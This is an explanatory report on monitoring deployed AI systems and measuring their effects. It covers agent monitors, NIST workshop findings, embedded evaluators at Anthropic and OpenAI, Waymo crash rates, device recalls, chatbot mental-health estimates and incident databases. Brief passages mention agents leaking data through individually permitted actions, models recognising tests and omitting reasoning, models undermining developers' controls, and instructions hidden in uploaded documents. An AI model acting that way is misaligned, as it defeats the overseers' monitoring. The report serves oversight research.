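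Later projects have used similar methods. Anthropic has used Clio to study which kinds of work people do with Claude. OpenAI researchers had models classify ChatGPT messages, so that no staff had to read them, and published statistics on how people use it. Anthropic has also described a method for monitoring agents that operate a computer. The method summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can recognise patterns such as fraudulent clicking on advertisements.

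### Monitoring agents over whole sequences of actions

It is often hard to tell from a single action whether an agent is doing something wrong. Suppose the benefits office gives an agent permission to open claimants' files, make spreadsheets and send emails. The agent opens 4,000 files, copies them into a spreadsheet and emails it to an address outside the office. The office has allowed each type of action, but together they leak thousands of people's data. Deleting a file, on the other hand, may look alarming until a reviewer sees that the agent created it a minute earlier as a temporary copy.

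A monitor needs to know what task an AI agent was given, what it was allowed to do and what it has done so far. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the monitor may read that too, although models can recognise tests and may leave things out of their written reasoning. Simple rules can catch clear breaches, such as sending any claimant's data outside the office. A language model can read the whole sequence of actions and judge whether it still fits the task.

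A monitor that reviews the sequence after the task has ended has the most information, but it can't stop the email from going out. Checking before each action makes that possible, but the monitor then has to decide quickly and from an incomplete record. An office could require approval before actions it can't undo and review everything else later.

Monitoring also takes more computation on long tasks. If a monitor rereads the whole history after each step of a 1,000-step task, it reads about 500,000 steps in total. Checking every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but lets the agent take up to 49 actions between checks. Baker and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax" in the form of slower, costlier or slightly less capable agents.

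When several agents work together, whoever monitors them also has to connect their records. Rao and colleagues report that communication delays can make it impossible to record what every agent is doing at a given moment. Giving each agent an identifier would help, but practitioners have no standard way to do this, and detailed records of an agent's activity could reveal who its user is.

### What practitioners told NIST

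Rao and colleagues published the report NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. They began with 23 papers and reviewed 87 in all. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a larger consortium. Those figures add up to 216, though the report gives the total as more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by subject, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions.

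They arrived at six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply them to the benefits case.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of flags that staff find to be wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Hours when the matching component is unavailable |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How often caseworkers accept a flag without opening the file |
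| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Attempts to hide instructions in uploaded documents |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether each stopped payment comes with a letter giving reasons |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Whether more claimants fall behind on their rent |

Human factors came up more in the workshops, and security more in the papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people interact with AI systems. For example, a benefits office could track server failures and attacks very well and still not know that its caseworkers had stopped opening files.

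Many of the barriers were practical. Participants said organisations often don't know what to measure or what to do when they find an anomaly. Vendors add AI features before customers have worked out how to monitor them, and employees use chatbots through personal accounts that their employers can't see. One participant said getting permission for a field study could take months, even when the study was exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

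The report is useful as a catalogue of problems, but it doesn't show how common each one is. The participants were people already interested in monitoring, and the literature review covered nothing published after June 2025. Rao and colleagues also didn't test whether any monitoring method reduces harm.

### What monitoring cannot see

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their data. A classifier may still screen each message as it passes through, but staff can't review the message later, compare it with others or recheck it with a better classifier. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it excluded some customers with these agreements from the analysis. These customers often have good reasons for wanting confidentiality, and their use may be among the most sensitive.

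Keeping more data creates risks. Logs from a therapy app, for example, could badly hurt people if they leaked. Privacy law or a contract may also prevent a deployer from sharing its logs with the developer, even when both want to find the same fault. Removing names helps, but a rare illness or an unusual job can still identify someone.

Developers see even less when people run downloaded models on their own machines. Workshop participants were particularly concerned that people could retrain such models to produce sexual images of children, and said that many organisations weren't monitoring for this. A platform that hosts modified models can inspect what people upload, but not what they do with private copies.

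Even complete conversation logs usually leave out what happened to the person afterwards. The deployer is often better placed to find out, but it may never tell the developer.

Companies may also have little reason to monitor their systems more closely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Workshop participants said that customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and that companies lack incentives to report what they find. A company that searches thoroughly will probably find more faults than a careless competitor, and may look less safe as a result. Companies can also be tempted to measure whatever is easiest, such as response times, and neglect harms that are harder to count.

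### Outside assessors inside AI companies

One response to these weak incentives is to let outsiders examine a company's systems from within. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough, because serious problems may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. The risk also depends on things that a test of the model can't show, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

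Developers used to have more control over what outside testing made public. The terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to submit publications for the company's written approval. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed internal models and how companies monitored their own use of AI, but each company approved which non-public information the report could include.

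Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff were receiving "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto its reports. Anthropic arranged this because it couldn't publish all the evidence about its safety work, some of which might help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders could examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

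For METR's first report under closer access, its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how well the company monitored its products. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

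OpenAI began a similar programme in November 2026 with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, including during internal use, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the work of the interpretability company Goodfire is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and resembles contract work.

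The remaining assessor, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, provides computing power but no payment, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about, but it will give a complete version of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

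Apollo Research has different restrictions. OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just for being unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Such conversations can reveal problems that an assessor wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that assessors can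 ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The OpenAI assessments mainly cover training and internal use, so they will reveal little about what happens to people like Marta. They can test whether OpenAI's monitors work, but OpenAI still chooses how much the assessors see. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, and it plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

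## How can a deployed system's effects on people be measured?

Even the complete logs in the benefits case wouldn't show whether Marta paid her rent. Her late fee appears only in her landlord's accounts. If Marta borrowed the rent from her sister, the sister is also out of pocket, and the system has no record of her.

Many other systems do harm that their logs can't record. A patient may not learn until months later, at a different hospital, that software misread a scan. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car never used it. To measure effects like these, researchers need data about people as well as systems, and a way to tell whether the system caused what happened to them.

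### What a causal claim needs

A causal claim needs an exposure (who came into contact with the system), an outcome (what happened to them) and a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the system. The comparison group is usually the hardest part, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the system at the same time.

Suppose 9% of the claimants the benefits system flags fall behind on rent within three months, compared with 4% of other claimants. The flags may not explain the whole difference, because the system tends to flag people with several jobs and irregular wages, who might have fallen behind more often anyway.

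A field trial solves this problem by randomly assigning people to two equal groups. The system checks one group's claims, and staff check the other's by hand. The groups are then alike on average except in how the office checked their claims, so if their arrears differ by more than chance would produce, the system is the likely cause.

Detecting a small effect requires a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in arrears from 5% to 6%, the office would need a little over 8,000 claimants in each group. The groups can also affect each other. If checking by hand takes up the caseworkers' time, claimants in both groups may wait longer for their money.

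A before-and-after study is cheaper. Suppose arrears rise from 5% to 8% in the year after the office adopts the system. Higher rents may have caused some of that rise, so the office looks at a similar city without the system, where arrears rose from 5% to 7% over the same year. The estimated effect is then (8 − 5) − (7 − 5), or one percentage point. This assumes that arrears in both cities would have risen by the same amount without the system, which nobody can check directly.

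| Method | What it could show in the benefits case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Whether software checks lead to more arrears than checks by hand | Slow and costly, and hard to justify if people already suspect harm |
| Before-and-after study | Whether arrears rose more than in a similar city | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Survey | Debts, stress and other losses that no agency records | People may not know software was involved, and those in most trouble may not reply |
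| Outside audit | Whether the system treats two claims differently when only the name differs | Tests the system's output, not what happens to the claimant afterwards |
| Linked records | Whether flagged claimants later appear in eviction records | Someone has to match people across agencies and find a fair comparison group |

Rao and colleagues repeatedly heard practitioners call for more guidance on field studies, but they left out measures of wider social and economic change to keep their report manageable.

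### A proposal to connect the data

Data on exposure and data on outcomes usually belong to different organisations. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should connect them. They describe three kinds of information:

- Integration data covers which companies build on a model and in which industries. The companies that host models usually have it.
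- Usage data covers what people do with the finished applications. Application developers usually have it.
- Impact and incident data comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and indicators such as employment rates.

Suppose a government receives 40 reports of wrongly stopped benefit payments, all involving the same model. Integration data would show how many agencies use that model. Usage data might show that the errors happen only where the model's flag stops payment automatically. If so, the agencies should change that rule before anyone retrains the model.

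Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking for a few figures, such as the volume of requests by industry and region, what people use applications for, and how long services are down each month. The UK's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer its surveys. Asking companies to volunteer data is quicker than compelling them, but the companies that share the most may not be typical.

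One objection is privacy, because people put personal details in their prompts. Stein and colleagues reply that governments can use conversations that users choose to donate, or methods that analyse data without identifying anyone. These approaches work better for usage statistics than for linked records, because to match a conversation with a later hospital admission, someone has to know whose conversation it was, at least until the match is made.

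Industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, so Stein and colleagues want independent researchers to have their own funding and access to data. As a cheap first step, they also suggest that government staff collect evidence of harm from public sources.

Companies may object that a breakdown by industry or region would show competitors gaps in the market. Stein and colleagues answer that limited publication could encourage useful competition. They also warn that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A government could probably avoid much of the problem by collecting detailed figures and publishing only broad totals. Details of incidents need more care, since attackers could learn from them what works.

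The proposal is a position paper, and Stein and colleagues call for research into which kinds of monitoring work. The record in other industries is encouraging but uneven. They note that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. Connecting data also doesn't provide a comparison group. If unemployment rises fastest in the regions that use AI most, the cause may be some other difference between those regions and the rest.

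### Driverless cars

Driving has some of the best public data on the effects of AI systems. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers driverless vehicles and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it and the crash meets the order's thresholds for harm or damage.

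NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and support recalls. At first, companies operating driverless cars had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting to roughly the level at which human drivers must call the police. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car, a change Consumer Reports criticised because regulators would have less data.

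The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, and without mileage a crash count can be misleading. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had 16 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Over the same period its driverless mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Its former competitor Cruise had 38 such crashes in 2023 but didn't publish comparable mileage, so outsiders can't say whether its cars were safer than Waymo's.

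These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers started with 1,692 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded events that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, as well as two reports without a usable description, which left 736. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 159 met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could compare its rate of such crashes with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

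| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Total | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. At human drivers' crash rate in each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes instead of 64, so the result isn't due to Waymo driving more in the safer cities. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes.

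The comparison still has weaknesses. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the small difference in San Francisco might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The human figures for that city also cover a much wider area than Waymo served, including Oakland. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be injured. This accounts for some of the 81% difference in injury crashes, though having fewer people at risk can also count as a benefit.

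The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average over about 50 million miles, so there was about a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer.

Waymo has published a newer comparison covering 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

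These choices greatly affect the human baseline. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. However, Waymo also counts more injury crashes by its own cars, and the overall reductions are almost identical, at 82% and 81%. It is reassuring that the two results agree and that Waymo publishes its data for others to check.

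Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. They support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the drivers now on those roads, but they don't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. They also can't be applied to other companies. When the IIHS study came out in July 2026, there was still no national requirement to report mileage, and its researchers said that reading every crash description by hand would become unsustainable as fleets grew.

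### Medical devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require prospective testing on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined how often such devices were later recalled.

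Of 950 AI-enabled medical devices checked against the FDA's recall database in November 2024, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be among the 60 recalled devices. Their odds of a recall were 2.8 times those of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of those without it were.

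Clinical testing would plausibly have caught some of these faults before sale. But manufacturers chose which devices to test, and the untested ones may differ in ways the adjustments missed. The study also didn't measure how much each device was used, as mileage does for cars. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to rush launches. Another possible explanation is that these companies' devices are used on more patients, so more people could notice a fault.

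Recall counts are also an awkward measure of harm, because a company that looks harder for faults may issue more recalls. The study didn't count software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

A newer study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 of them were recalled. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to have a first recall as devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with no difference, or with one as large as Lee and colleagues found. Both studies measured recalls, so neither shows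 how many patients faulty devices harmed.

### Chatbots and mental health

With chatbots, even the number of people at risk is uncertain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. Some people are in more than one group. City AM's *ChatGPT* calculated that 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million users. With that many users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

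False alarms are a problem here, as they are for classifiers. If OpenAI's methods wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, those errors alone would produce an estimate of 0.05%. The methods can also miss people, because signs of risk may be spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some users were ill before they used it, and some may have turned to it because they were in crisis. The chatbot could have made some of them worse and persuaded others to get help, and the percentage would include both groups. A rise in the percentage could mean more harm, better detection or a change in who uses the product.

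OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies falling short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. That is useful evidence about the model's behaviour, although the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures don't measure whether users were better off a month later.

A field trial could measure these effects. It would be wrong to give people a version that OpenAI believed to be harmful, but the company could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting for it. The trial would have to be very large, because the most serious outcomes are rare. If 1 in 1,000 users would normally have a psychiatric emergency admission during the trial, researchers would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of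 detecting a 10% difference in that rate. OpenAI has enough users for this, but it doesn't know which of them went to hospital, and hospitals don't know whether their patients had been using ChatGPT, or which version.

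## What do incident databases record, and what can be learnt from them?

People can collect individual cases of harm even when nobody can match a chatbot's users to hospital records. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public archive. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, fills it mainly from news reports. The database's founders took the idea from aviation and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and hoped that a record of past failures would make similar ones less likely. The database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, its entries were numbered up to 1,618.

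### One entry, from court filing to published record

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained wrong citations and other errors, some of which an AI tool had invented, and the opposing lawyers noticed. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter, as Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported. Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* also covered it.

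Anyone can submit such an article to the AI Incident Database. The form asks for its web address, title, author, date and full text. It also asks whether the article describes an incident or an "issue", which is a risk that hasn't yet led to a specific event. An editor then decides whether the case belongs in the database, using five questions set out by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

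- Did a specific event take place?
- Was an identifiable AI system involved?
- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there real harm, or a credible near harm?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editor's third question is whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A data leak at an AI company doesn't qualify if ordinary software caused it. For legal errors, the answer to the fourth question depends on whether anyone used the text. An invented citation isn't an incident if a lawyer deletes it from a private draft, but it is if the firm files it in court.

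The editor, in this case Daniel Atherton, then writes a title, a short description and a set of tags. *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database is dated 9 April, when the firm filed the motion, although the press reported it on 21 April. The tags name Sullivan & Cromwell and Dietderich among the deployers, and the court, the opposing law firm, clients and the parties to the case among those harmed. The entry lists the developer only as "Generative AI developers", because the public doesn't know which tool the firm used.

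Editors add later articles about an event to its existing entry. An earlier copy of the AI Incident Database page had only the Reuters article, and editors added the other two later. A fine or lawsuit over the same motion would also go there. If the same system caused a similar harm in a similar way again, editors could record the new event as a "variant" of the first. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced these categories after submissions that didn't meet the criteria for an incident had piled up in the review queue.

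Incidents are slow to reach the database. Entries 1549 and 1551 concern events of 17 June, so if the database numbers its entries in order, it added Incident 1558 on or after that date, at least eight weeks after the newspapers covered it.

### Other databases and a common form

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news, but language models do most of the sorting. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small model first discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models also classify each article separately, and if most articles in a group are labelled differently from the group, the group's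 label changes. Another model writes the title, summary and tags from three of the articles, and checks whether the monitor already lists the event.

The monitor has its own entry for the law firm's motion, the OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026). It classifies the event as an incident because the false citations misled the court. The entry is dated 21 April and lists only "Business" as an affected stakeholder, whereas Atherton tagged the court, the liquidators and the parties. A researcher who counted harms to courts, or sorted incidents by date, would get different results for this motion from the two databases.

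The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes its entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so it isn't an independent source of cases. The fourth collection, AIAAIC, is broader. It covers "incidents and controversies" involving algorithms and automation as well as AI, and began as a private project in June 2019, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It had more than 850 entries when Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared it with the AI Incident Database.

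| Database | Source of entries | What qualifies | Size or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research | Harm or near harm that AI helped to cause | Entry numbers up to 1,618 in July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles sorted by language models | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | About 10 or 30 a day (the OECD gives both figures) |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same cases, with added classifications | 1,600 incidents |
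| AIAAIC | Public submissions, filtered before publication | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | More than 850 in 2022 |

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 a day. Even the lower of the OECD's figures is six times that rate. Part of the difference comes from definitions. If a factory robot starts swinging its arm dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and stops itself, they usually don't, because a safeguard worked as designed. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which could cover both cases. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult.

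The OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to reduce this problem. Its criteria include the date and country, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the system's data, model and task. The monitor already uses some of these fields. Its entry for the court motion lists the task as "content generation", the business function as "compliance and justice", and the harm as being to reputation and the public interest.

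A shared form makes entries easier to compare but can't supply facts that nobody has published. A journalist could use the law firm's letter to fill in the country and the industry, but not the model or its data. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

Marta's stopped payment would meet the inclusion rules of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, but neither has an entry for it because nobody wrote an article about it.

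### Why the counts rise and fall

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. The database's newer figures could also be read as an increase. It added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, and 148 between May and July.

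At least 15 of those 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. They include 14 of the 25 entries about political influence. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated videos around an election there led him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. The search was useful because the international press had missed many of them. But the cluster results from where an editor looked, and Atherton warns readers against treating it as a measure of how often harm occurs.

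The mix of cases also depends on how easily someone can discover a fault. At least 11 of the 148 entries involve false or faulty quotations and citations in court papers. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check these papers, which are usually public. Only eight entries fall under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions. The closest of these to Marta's case concerns face-verification failures that disrupted access to social grants in South Africa. Atherton and McGregor expect harms inside private organisations or through ordinary administration to be under-represented, and wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language reporting to be over-represented.

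Duplicate entries inflate the OECD's figures. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fatal crash could produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the court rules. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is reclassifying older cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database's totals for past years keep changing as editors add old cases.

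More use of AI would also produce more incidents, even if the technology were no more dangerous. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that the number of reported incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events is stable. That makes a sharp increase in danger less likely, but the number of news events is a poor measure of use. If AI news doubled while use tripled, a stable share would mean that incidents per use had fallen by a third. Comparing incident rates requires a measure of use, like the mileage figures for robotaxis, and none exists for AI in general.

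Shares of coverage have a similar problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share over time. Suppose privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 incidents one year and 150 of 2,000 the next. Its share falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though the number of privacy incidents rises by 50%.

Counts of severe incidents are even less certain, because people disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the reviewers discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings, several language models matched those ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each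 other. This is encouraging for the tracker, though the reviewers' agreement was a low standard to meet. MIT also tested its instructions for another classification on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so it plans a larger study with some cases held back.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can estimate the total number of incidents in the same way, by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 appear on both.

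The second list contains 50 of the first list's 200 incidents, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 600:

200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600

The lists contain 300 different incidents between them, so about 300 of the estimated 600 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 480 to 710.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both lists rely on the same newspapers. Suppose there were really 1,200 incidents and the press covered 600 of them. Two lists drawn at random from those 600 would share about 50 entries, compared with about 25 if they were drawn from all 1,200. The formula would again give 600, missing every incident that the press did not cover.

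The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that the database had missed no incidents, even if it had missed many.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the two lists describe ten of the shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. It would be better to compare a press-based list with an independent source, such as complaints to an ombudsman or decisions overturned on appeal. In the benefits case, the office's appeal records might include Marta's case even though no newspaper reported it.

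### What aviation, drug and device reporting found

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports of such near misses since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it voluntarily and in confidence. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, expert analysts code the reports, and the published accounts leave out identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, had NASA run the scheme because NASA can't punish pilots. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional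 mistake gets some protection from FAA penalties, though not for crimes or accidents.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting outside a regulator. They reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that a single scheme rarely serves both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. An AI engineer who could describe a near miss to a body like NASA would probably reveal more than a press-based database could find. Even the ASRS can't show how common a mistake is. Pilots who fear a penalty gain most from its protection, so punishable mistakes are probably over-represented.

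Medical researchers have measured how much voluntary reporting misses. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reported side effects with those found by other means. The median share that went unreported was 94%. If reporting rose from 6% to 12%, the number of reports would double even if no more patients were harmed.

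Reporting was even worse for medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA, and were less likely to report the more serious ones. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

Incomplete reports can still help prevent harm. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. These reports could not establish the risk, but they led health officials to recommend postponing use of the vaccine while they investigated. A study comparing sick and healthy infants then found a strong link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

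### Finding a danger without knowing the number of users

Drug regulators look for products with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of harm. The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a government receives these reports:

| Product | Reports mentioning self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |

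Self-harm makes up 15% of Chatbot A's reports and 2% of the others', a ratio of 7.5. If Chatbot A's share were also 2%, it would have 4 self-harm reports instead of 30. The 95% interval for the ratio is about 4.8 to 11.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Regulators often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports and a statistical test suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

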